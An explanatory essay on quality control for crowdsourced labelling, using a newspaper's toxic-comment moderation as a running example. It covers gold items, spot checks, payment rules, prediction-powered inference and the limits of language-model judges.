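Gold sets are usually small because someone has to establish each answer, so the same items appear repeatedly. Jung and Lease warn that workers memorise and share the answers when requesters reuse gold items. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers who pool what they have seen can also identify gold items while a job is still running, even if those items look exactly like the rest.

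A simulation based on the records of two real labelling jobs modelled workers who answered only the questions they believed to be gold. In the larger job, with 76,183 labels from 230 workers, the workers could have saved about half their time while keeping their average accuracy above the required 70%. That result assumes every worker took part. The analysis of the smaller job suggests that if only one in ten did, those workers would save almost no time.

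In an experiment Checco and colleagues ran with 244 workers, people behaved better than the simulation assumed. Some workers had a tool that correctly marked every gold question in a task about customer reviews. They spent more time on the marked questions but were no less accurate on the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, against 79.4% for workers without the tool. The researchers suggest that knowing where the checks were may have reduced stress. However, the workers knew they were in a study, and the researchers supplied the tool, so people who seek out such a tool to save time may behave differently.

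A larger gold set makes repeated items less conspicuous. If 50 annotators each get 50 gold items from a pool of 50, every gold item receives 50 labels, while an ordinary comment might receive three. With a pool of 1,000, each gold item would receive 2.5 labels on average, but the newspaper would need 20 times as many expert answers and would also have to keep replacing old items. Cheaper precautions may not be enough, since Checco's *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* reports that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice.

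Software can generate gold items at lower cost. In a method that Oleson and colleagues call programmatic gold, people examine the mistakes in earlier work and decide how to alter items with known answers so that the new items test for the same mistakes. The typos that Ho and colleagues planted in their proofreading experiment worked similarly. The newspaper could insert the coded insult into comments that moderators had judged harmless to create many comments known to be toxic.

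The newspaper can use generated items to test a known blind spot as often as it wants, but not to find one that nobody has noticed. Generated items can also leak, because variants of the same original resemble one another. The newspaper should check that the altered comments read naturally, since an insult in an odd place could show annotators that the comment is a gold item.

### Giving gold to only a few annotators

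*Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) reduces the cost by testing only a few annotators on gold items and using their ordinary labels to estimate the accuracy of the rest.

Suppose 40% of comments are toxic, and gold items show that Ana catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. When Ana marks a comment "toxic", it really is toxic 75% of the time. When she marks one "not toxic", it is toxic 7.7% of the time. Ben then labels many of the same comments. He marks "toxic" 62.5% of those that Ana flagged and 15.4% of those that she did not. If *x* is the share of toxic comments Ben catches and *y* the share of harmless ones he flags, then

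0.75*x* + 0.25*y* = 0.625

0.077*x* + 0.923*y* = 0.154.

Solving for *x* and *y* shows that Ben catches 80% of toxic comments (*x*) and flags 10% of harmless ones (*y*), although he has never seen a gold item. His reward is a constant multiplied by *x* − *y*, which is 0.7. His labels can now be used to assess other annotators, and theirs to assess still more.

The calculation corrects for Ana's mistakes, so on average Ben earns the same whether the newspaper compares him with a good annotator or a mediocre one. It fails only if Ana's labels are unrelated to the truth, for example because she always gives the same answer. Goel and Faltings prove that Ben earns the most by working carefully and honestly, whatever the others do, if the reward is large enough to justify the effort and his judgment is better than guessing. This is a stronger guarantee than peer prediction usually offers.

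In a simulation with 780 annotators, the requester gave 30 gold items to each of the first five and assessed the rest through shared items. Honest annotators earned positive rewards on average. Those who ignored the items earned about zero, and those who reported the opposite of what they thought lost money. The requester paid for 150 labels on gold items instead of the 23,400 needed to test everyone.

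Goel and Faltings also got good results in a small trial on Mechanical Turk, reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018). They asked 129 workers whether paragraphs mixed sentences from fewer than three news stories. Workers promised an unspecified bonus for good performance were right 70.9% of the time on average, while those who had the payment rule explained to them were right 79.2% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from the clearer information rather than from the rule itself.

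The savings depend on annotators' errors being conditionally independent and on each annotator treating all the comments in a batch the same way. The coded insult violates both assumptions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 comments are toxic, including 100 coded ones, and that Ana and Ben each catch 95% of ordinary toxic comments and 5% of coded ones, and wrongly flag 10% of harmless comments. Ana's *x* − *y* is correctly measured as 0.625 using random gold items. Ben's true figure is the same, but the equations give 1.03 because he and Ana miss the same comments. Another annotator who wrongly flags harmless comments at the same rate but catches 95% of all toxic comments, coded ones included, is correctly scored at 0.85 and earns less than Ben.

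A value above 1 is impossible if the assumptions hold, so the newspaper would have a warning in this case. But a smaller overlap in errors would raise Ben's score without producing an impossible value. To catch such cases, the newspaper could also give every annotator a few gold items and look for people whose gold scores are much lower than their inferred scores.

### Showing annotators the right answer

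Gold items can also help annotators learn. With "visible gold", annotators see the correct answer and their score immediately after they submit a gold item. Annotator B could learn to recognize the coded insult this way. By contrast, feedback from the filter would teach A that flagging the insult costs money.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested visible gold on Mechanical Turk with 140 photos of one to 14 faces each. Workers had to draw a box around each face. The researchers measured each box's overlap with the correct box as the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered, and counted a missed face as zero.

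| Condition | Average overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed payment, no visible gold | 73.7 |
| Very low fixed payment, with the rest as a bonus for correct boxes | 59.5 |
| One item in five is visible gold, with a warning for poor work | 75.5 |
| The same, with a bonus for good work instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Improved visible gold | 79.3 |

Adding visible gold items produced a small but statistically significant gain. Whether workers faced a warning or could earn a bonus made no significant difference. The improved version combined a bonus with a running on-screen accuracy score. It tested workers often at first and less often later, gave them another gold item whenever they failed one, and blocked them after three failures in a row if their average was also too low. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from removing weak workers rather than teaching them.

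The bonus without visible gold did poorly. Workers were guaranteed only four cents per photo, however many faces it contained, and had to trust the requester to pay the rest. Hettiachchi and colleagues think many were unwilling to do the extra work on those terms. A newspaper that moves most of its pay into a bonus for gold items could have the same problem.

Showing annotators the gold answers also lets them notice and report mistakes in them. But anyone who sees an answer can pass it on, so the newspaper has to replace these items more often.

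A medical image contest used the same kind of feedback and based its prizes on gold items. Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023), in *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*, asked users of a phone app to mark B-lines, bright streaks in lung ultrasound images that can indicate congestion. Five experts had labelled 200 randomly sampled gold frames, and the researchers combined the experts' labels for each frame into one answer. The app mixed these with 200 test frames, showing one gold frame for every two test frames. It showed gold frames with and without B-lines equally often. Contestants couldn't tell that a frame was gold until they had submitted their answer and seen the experts' answer.

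Over 60 hours, 214 people submitted 21,154 answers in two contests, each with a $100 prize pool. The prizes depended only on accuracy on gold frames. For each test frame, the researchers combined the answers of the five contestants who had recently done best on gold frames. They compared this crowd answer and one expert's labels with the combined labels of the other four experts, leaving out each of the five experts in turn. The crowd's average squared error in the number of B-lines was 0.239, against 0.308 for individual experts. On a measure of how closely the lines matched, where 1 is perfect, the crowd scored 0.755 and individual experts 0.643.

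The crowd had the advantage of combining five answers, chosen from about 70 per frame, while each expert worked alone. Several of the researchers also work for Centaur Labs, which makes the app, and the study had no group that competed without gold frames. The study still shows that gold items can be used to identify good annotators for a difficult task with little prize money. The gold was the larger expense, since five experts had to label all 200 frames before the contest could begin.

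## Held-out expert labels and random spot checks

A spot check tests an annotator on ordinary work. After the annotator has labelled a batch of comments, the newspaper picks a few at random, and an expert labels them without seeing the annotator's answers or the filter's. Because the newspaper picks the comments after the work is done, annotators can't recognise them or warn one another about them, as they can with gold items.

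The newspaper needs one set of expert labels for spot checks, which determine pay, and a separate held-out set for auditing the accuracy of the annotators and the filter. The audit set should not be used for pay or training. A filter trained on the audit comments would do better on them than on new ones. Annotators who earned bonuses on those comments would learn what the checking moderator likes, which may differ from what is correct, so it is safer for different moderators to label the audit set.

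Klie, Haladjian and colleagues point out in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) that most projects don't justify the size of such samples, and that the samples are often too small. The newspaper needs about 384 expert labels to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, or 138 to estimate it to within five points.

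If the newspaper only has to accept or reject a batch of labels, it can check fewer of them. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a factory inspection method that they found could cut the number of checks by up to half. For example, it could check 79 labels and accept the batch if at most seven are wrong. A batch with 5% errors would pass about 96% of the time, and a batch with 15% errors about 8% of the time.

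### Why annotators' reports are not enough

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) makes the case for using experts to set pay. It studies payment rules that use only annotators' reports and need no prior knowledge of how those reports are related. Annotators can report either a considered judgment or a signal that takes little effort to obtain.

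Suppose 40% of comments are toxic and a different 40%, unrelated to toxicity, are long. Annotators who read carefully misjudge toxicity 5% of the time, and annotators who only glance at the length misjudge length 5% of the time. The newspaper then receives the same pattern of agreements and disagreements whether everyone reports toxicity honestly or everyone marks long comments "toxic". A rule that depends only on the reports has to pay the same in both cases, so the annotators are all better off if they all judge length, because they avoid the reading.

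Gao and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind has some setting in which this happens. Honesty can still pay best in other settings, if careful judgments agree more closely than any low-effort signal does and the extra pay covers the effort. But the newspaper can't tell from the reports which setting it is in.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to rules that use outside information, such as Liu and Chen's, which uses the text of the comments and the share that are toxic. That rule also fails on the length example in an earlier section, however. The score that discounts a chatbot's answers is better protected, but only against low-effort signals that the requester has thought to collect.

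### Paying for a few checked labels

Expert labels are outside information of the most useful kind. Gao and colleagues propose a very simple rule. With probability *k*, an expert checks a label and the annotator's pay for it depends on whether the two agree. Otherwise the annotator gets a flat fee. Careful work pays if

*k* × (expected reward for a checked careful label − expected reward for a checked careless label) ≥ cost of care.

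A $1 bonus each time a checked label matches the expert's makes reading worthwhile if the newspaper checks at least 5.7% of comments. This assumes that careful annotators match the expert 95% of the time, annotators who mark everything "not toxic" match 60% of the time, and reading a comment costs two cents. If only one comment in ten is toxic, marking everything "not toxic" matches the expert 90% of the time, and the newspaper would have to check 40% of comments. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance would lower this to about 12%, but would encourage annotators to flag too many comments, as balanced gold items do.

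Gao and colleagues found that paying for agreement with colleagues on the unchecked comments, instead of paying a flat fee, can increase the number of checks needed. Suppose the newspaper in the first example pays five cents for each unchecked label that matches a colleague's. If everyone else marks everything "not toxic", a lone careful reader marks 41% of comments "toxic" and loses five cents on each of those that goes unchecked. The newspaper now has to check 10.9% of comments before that person gains by reading. It has to check 7% even to make universal honesty pay better than universal carelessness, because two careful annotators sometimes disagree while careless ones never do. With the flat fee, checking 5.7% is enough whatever the others do.

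The general theorem requires that, if there were no checks and effort were no burden, annotators would earn more by all reporting the low-effort signal than by all reporting honestly. Gao and colleagues show that the peer-prediction rules they examined meet this condition under assumptions they consider natural. They also report that a peer-grading system with spot checks and a flat reward worked well over three years in a large class.

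Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that the comparison depends on three restrictive assumptions: the size of the rewards is fixed, pay is added up item by item, and careless annotators all see the same low-effort signal. The first objection clearly holds for a newspaper that can choose its bonus, because with a $2 bonus it could halve the checks without changing the average payout.

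They also simulated 50 annotators who competed for pay based on their rank. Simply scoring annotators on matches with one another was better at bringing out a moderately high level of effort than checking 60% of the items. But the simulated annotators had no low-effort signal to share, and they always reported what they saw. Xu and colleagues accept that such signals could make the criticism of peer prediction very strong, and give the example of annotators who reward a chatbot for sounding authoritative. Gao and colleagues' assumptions are more realistic for a newspaper whose annotators all have access to the same chatbots.

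Bigger bonuses on fewer checks also make pay depend more on luck. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that people judge whether the pay they received was fair, not whether it would have been fair on average. In their peer-grading experiments, the payments from most peer-prediction rules poorly tracked the quality of people's work.

Spot checks can have the same problem, but part of it is easy to fix. Suppose the newspaper checks each of 200 comments with 6% probability and pays $1 per match. A careful annotator earns an average bonus of $11.40, with a standard deviation of $3.28, mostly because the number of checks varies. If the newspaper always checks exactly 12 of the 200, the average stays the same and the standard deviation falls to 75 cents.

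A more serious limitation is that spot checks give annotators little reason to read the comments when a signal that takes less effort is almost as accurate. If a chatbot matches the expert 93% of the time and a careful annotator 95%, reading adds only two cents to the expected value of a $1 bonus, even if an expert checks every comment. Gao and colleagues note that nobody would want to pay for effort if the low-effort signal were perfect. But the newspaper has reason to care about even a nearly perfect chatbot's mistakes, since the filter may make the same ones.

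### Combining an expert bonus with a model bonus

A newspaper that already pays for agreement with its filter may want to keep doing so and add a few expert checks. Suppose an annotator is 95% sure that a comment is toxic and 90% sure that the filter will call it harmless. An expert, whom we assume to be right, checks 5% of labels, and the filter determines the bonus for the rest. If *E* is the expert bonus and *M* the model bonus, the annotator expects

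0.05 × 0.95*E* + 0.95 × 0.10*M*

for the honest label and

0.05 × 0.05*E* + 0.95 × 0.90*M*

for the other one. Honesty pays only if 0.045*E* is greater than 0.76*M*, so the expert bonus has to be about 17 times the model bonus. If the model bonus is five cents, the expert bonus has to be more than 84 cents.

The multiple depends heavily on how often the expert checks and on how sure the annotator is:

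| Share of labels checked | Annotator 95% sure of the label | Annotator 70% sure of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 times | 198 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 38 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.9 times | 2 times |

Without a model bonus, any expert bonus favours the honest label, because the annotator earns it only by agreeing with the expert. The bonus must still be large enough to cover the cost of reading. With 5% of labels checked and the same costs and accuracies as before, it must be about $1.14.

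The model bonus has one advantage. The filter is right on most comments, so reading carefully also helps annotators match it. If the filter is right on 90% of comments of either kind, a five-cent model bonus reduces the expert bonus needed to make reading worthwhile from $1.14 to about 38 cents. But annotators need an expert bonus of 84 cents to label the coded insult honestly, because the filter is likely to miss it. At 38 cents, they would read every comment and still mark the insult "not toxic".

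### Correcting a model's scores with expert labels

The newspaper can use the filter to measure accuracy without paying anyone for agreeing with it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Applied to an annotator, the method has three steps. The newspaper scores all of the annotator's labels against the filter. On a random sample, it also scores them against an expert and works out the average gap between the two scores. It then adds that gap to the overall score:

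corrected accuracy = agreement with the filter on all labels + average of (agreement with the expert − agreement with the filter) on the sample.

Annotator A, who knows the coded insult, agrees with the filter on 88.4% of comments. Scoring A against expert labels instead adds 9.6 points on average, so A's corrected accuracy is 98%. Annotator B, who doesn't know the insult, agrees with the filter on 95.9% of comments, but scoring B against expert labels subtracts 9 points on average, so B's corrected accuracy is 86.9%. Both corrected figures are right on average, however bad the filter is.

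An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The table gives the standard errors with 200 expert labels, assuming the filter has scored so many other labels that chance variation in the overall score is negligible.

| | Expert labels alone | Corrected score | Corrected score with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1.0 points | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Annotator B | 2.4 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

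For A, the correction more than doubles the standard error, so the newspaper would have done better to ignore the filter. A is wrong on only 2% of comments, so agreement with the expert hardly varies from one comment to the next. But the filter's score differs from the expert's on every coded comment, 10% of the total, so the correction varies with the number of coded comments that happen to be in the sample of 200. In the formula, the variance of the gap is 0.091, while the variance of A's correctness is only 0.020. Dividing each by 200 and taking the square root gives the two standard errors.

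To deal with this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the filter's information a weight λ:

estimate = expert-based score on the sample + λ × (agreement with the filter on all labels − agreement with the filter on the sample).

With λ at 0, the newspaper uses only the expert labels, and with λ at 1 it gets the plain correction. When there are many more labels than the expert has checked, the best λ is the covariance between the expert-based and filter-based scores divided by the variance of the filter-based score. This is about 0.15 for A and 0.78 for B. With these values, the filter helps a little in both cases, making 200 expert labels as informative as 228 for A and 253 for B.

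The newspaper has to estimate the best weight from the same scarce expert labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted method can therefore do worse than expert labels alone, contrary to the claim in *PPI++* that it always does better. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the two scores is above 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert labels. That threshold is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20. A's correlation is 0.35, so the method probably helps the newspaper if it has 200 labels. Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also make the margin of error look too small. *No Free Lunch* recommends choosing the weight on half of the labels and estimating on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

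The correction also requires that the expert labels be a random sample of the work the newspaper wants to measure, and that the filter not have trained on them. A filter that had memorised the expert's answers would match them on the sample, so the gap would disappear there but remain in the rest of the work. When there are too few expert labels for separate training and correction sets, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposes training on some of the labels, correcting with the rest and rotating the roles.

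Mani and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used essentially the same estimators. People who evaluate language models have been slower to adopt them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation systems still treat a model's judgments as the truth or rely on rough fixes, and proposes building the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate.

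### How many expert labels can a model save?

The same correction works when the newspaper audits its filter. A language model judges whether the filter was right on many comments, and experts do so on a few. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate how far this can reduce the number of expert labels needed. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, *n* expert labels plus any number of the judge's verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as *n* / (1 − ρ²) expert labels alone would. They prove that, for yes/no scores, no other unbiased method can exceed this limit if it treats the judge as a black box and samples items at random.

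They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed, which is the limit Kohli cites.

The reason is clearest when the filter and the judge are each wrong on 10% of comments but never on the same one. They then disagree on 20% of comments, and the judge is wrong in half of those cases, so a disagreement doesn't show which of the two made the mistake. If they share some errors, the judge also misses some of the filter's mistakes. The table shows what 200 expert labels would be worth for different degrees of overlap, including the two correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

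| Errors of filter and judge | 200 expert labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| Never on the same comment | 360 |
| Independent | 328 |
| Correlation of 0.26 (different model families) | 275 |
| Correlation of 0.36 (same family) | 260 |
| Always on the same comments | 200 |

Choosing a judge from another family is therefore worth about 15 expert labels in this example.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, the potential saving in labels was often well below half. With yes/no verdicts, it exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The earlier studies they review rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

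The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, a set of expert labels could be as useful as one up to four times its size. A judge that sees the whole thread might be that much more accurate than a filter that uses only a comment's words. Dorner and colleagues stress that the limit also applies to crowdworkers. Once the newspaper's filter is more accurate than its annotators, even an unlimited supply of their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels the newspaper needs to evaluate the filter.

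### Checking only the disagreements

Because experts are expensive, a newspaper may want to show them only the comments on which an annotator and the filter disagree. It would then be assuming that both are right whenever they agree.

B disagrees with the filter on 41 of 1,000 comments. An expert checks those 41 and finds that B was wrong on 36 and the filter on 5. The newspaper would conclude that B is 96.4% accurate and the filter 99.5%. The true figures are 86.9% and 90%, because B and the filter were both wrong on another 95 comments that nobody checked.

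Checking a small random sample of the agreements would reveal the problem. B and the filter are both wrong on about one in ten of the comments they agree on, so an expert who checked 30 of them would find at least one shared mistake about 96% of the time. The newspaper can still check disagreements more often, as long as it also checks some agreements and weights the results by each group's share of all the comments.

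Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and re-examine only the patients on whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of the field, says experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates.

Expert labels on only the comments where two filters disagree are enough to measure how much more accurate one filter is than the other. When both give a comment the same yes/no label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the comment doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. The improved filter from an earlier example disagrees with the current one on 80 of 1,000 comments and is right on all 80. An expert who reads only those 80 can establish that the improved filter is eight percentage points more accurate, but not whether its accuracy is 98% or much lower.

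Calculating each model's accuracy from the difference between them requires additional information. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* uses such information to evaluate two versions of a medical model, with experts reviewing only 307 of 4,302 episodes. The updated model's estimated specificity was 87.5%, close to the 88.9% found in a separate full validation. The confidence interval was wider (83.9% to 92.0%, compared with 86.2% to 91.2%) because the method relied on additional estimates that were also uncertain.

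Checking only disagreements also affects what annotators report. Suppose the newspaper pays a bonus for every label that either matches the filter or, after a disagreement, is one an expert approves. Let *a* be the annotator's confidence in a label and *m* the probability that the filter will give the opposite label, and assume the two are independent. The honest label earns the bonus with probability (1 − *m*) + *ma*, and the opposite label with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*). The honest label is therefore more likely to earn the bonus only if *a* is greater than *m*.

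Having a human review only the labels that the model disagrees with is much better than paying for matching alone, but any such scheme can still reward annotators for giving a label they think is wrong. Suppose an annotator is 90% sure that a filter will miss a comment. If she is also 95% sure that the comment is toxic, she does best to say so, but if she is only 80% sure, she does better to agree with the filter. If the comment contains an insult that the filter never catches, she does better to agree with the filter unless she is certain that the comment is toxic.

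### When experts are wrong

Gao and colleagues' rule doesn't require perfect experts. If the moderator makes random mistakes on 5% of comments, A matches the moderator on 93.2% of comments and B on 83.2%. The gap shrinks from 11.1 points to 10, but A still earns more.

But if the moderator has never heard of the coded insult and labels everything else correctly, the expert labels are identical to the filter's. The correction is zero, A's score stays at 88.4% and B's at 95.9%, and the newspaper believes that experts have confirmed both figures. A larger audit set labelled by the same moderator would not help. The newspaper needs moderators with different backgrounds, who label the same comments separately before they compare answers.

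Experts can also disagree without any of them making a mistake, as the researchers who judged AI safety proposals for *TASTE* often did. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate language models on decisions executives face, acknowledges that different experts would have produced different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the organisers lose access to the original experts. The newspaper would face the same problem if its moderators changed between two audits, since a rise in the filter's score might only mean that the new moderators were more lenient. Asking the new moderators to relabel some of the old comments would show how much of the change was due to them.

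Disagreement is greatest when annotators choose between two chatbot answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many expert checks a company would need to detect careless work on this kind of task. In its model, as in the one behind golden questions, a careless annotator considers only some of the items and guesses the rest. The company wants to distinguish, for example, someone who considers every item from someone who considers only 80%.

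On three of four preference datasets, the company would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reduce the chance of error to a reasonable level. That range is optimistic because it assumes the company can estimate how the whole population would divide on each pair. If annotators label 1,000 pairs a week and the company reviews them weekly, experts would have to redo a large part of the work. The researchers remark that the company could then hire the experts to do the annotation, but would still need a way to assess them. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer checks were enough.

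As with golden questions, the number of checks needed depends on how often careful people agree. Suppose 70% of careful annotators and 70% of experts would prefer the first answer in every pair. A careful annotator then agrees with an expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on every fifth item agrees 56.4% of the time. The company would need about 3,800 checks for this gap to be twice its standard error. If 95% of people agreed on every pair, the agreement rates would be 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 50 checks would be enough.

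Liu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing annotators with themselves. The company shows each annotator some items twice and counts how often the two answers match. If careful people repeat their answer 95% of the time, someone who considers only 80% of the items repeats theirs 86% of the time, and about two dozen repeated items are enough to tell them apart. This works no matter how evenly people are split on the question, and it requires no expert time.

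Self-consistency is a good test for random clicking, which is the only kind of carelessness in the model, but not for the behaviour that a model-based reward encourages. An annotator who always prefers the longer answer, or copies a chatbot that gives the same reply every time, is consistent and would score higher than a careful person who occasionally changes their answer. B would also pass, by marking the coded insult "not toxic" both times.

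The study also compares a single bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with the number of labels that pass. Under the second arrangement, the company's loss from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of labels checked. Going from 50 to 200 checks would cut the loss by a factor of about four, compared with 2.3 for the single bonus, which improves at the same slow rate as the golden-question test. A newspaper that can afford only a few expert checks per annotator should therefore pay a small amount for each checked label that passes, rather than set a cut-off that a careful person can miss by one label.
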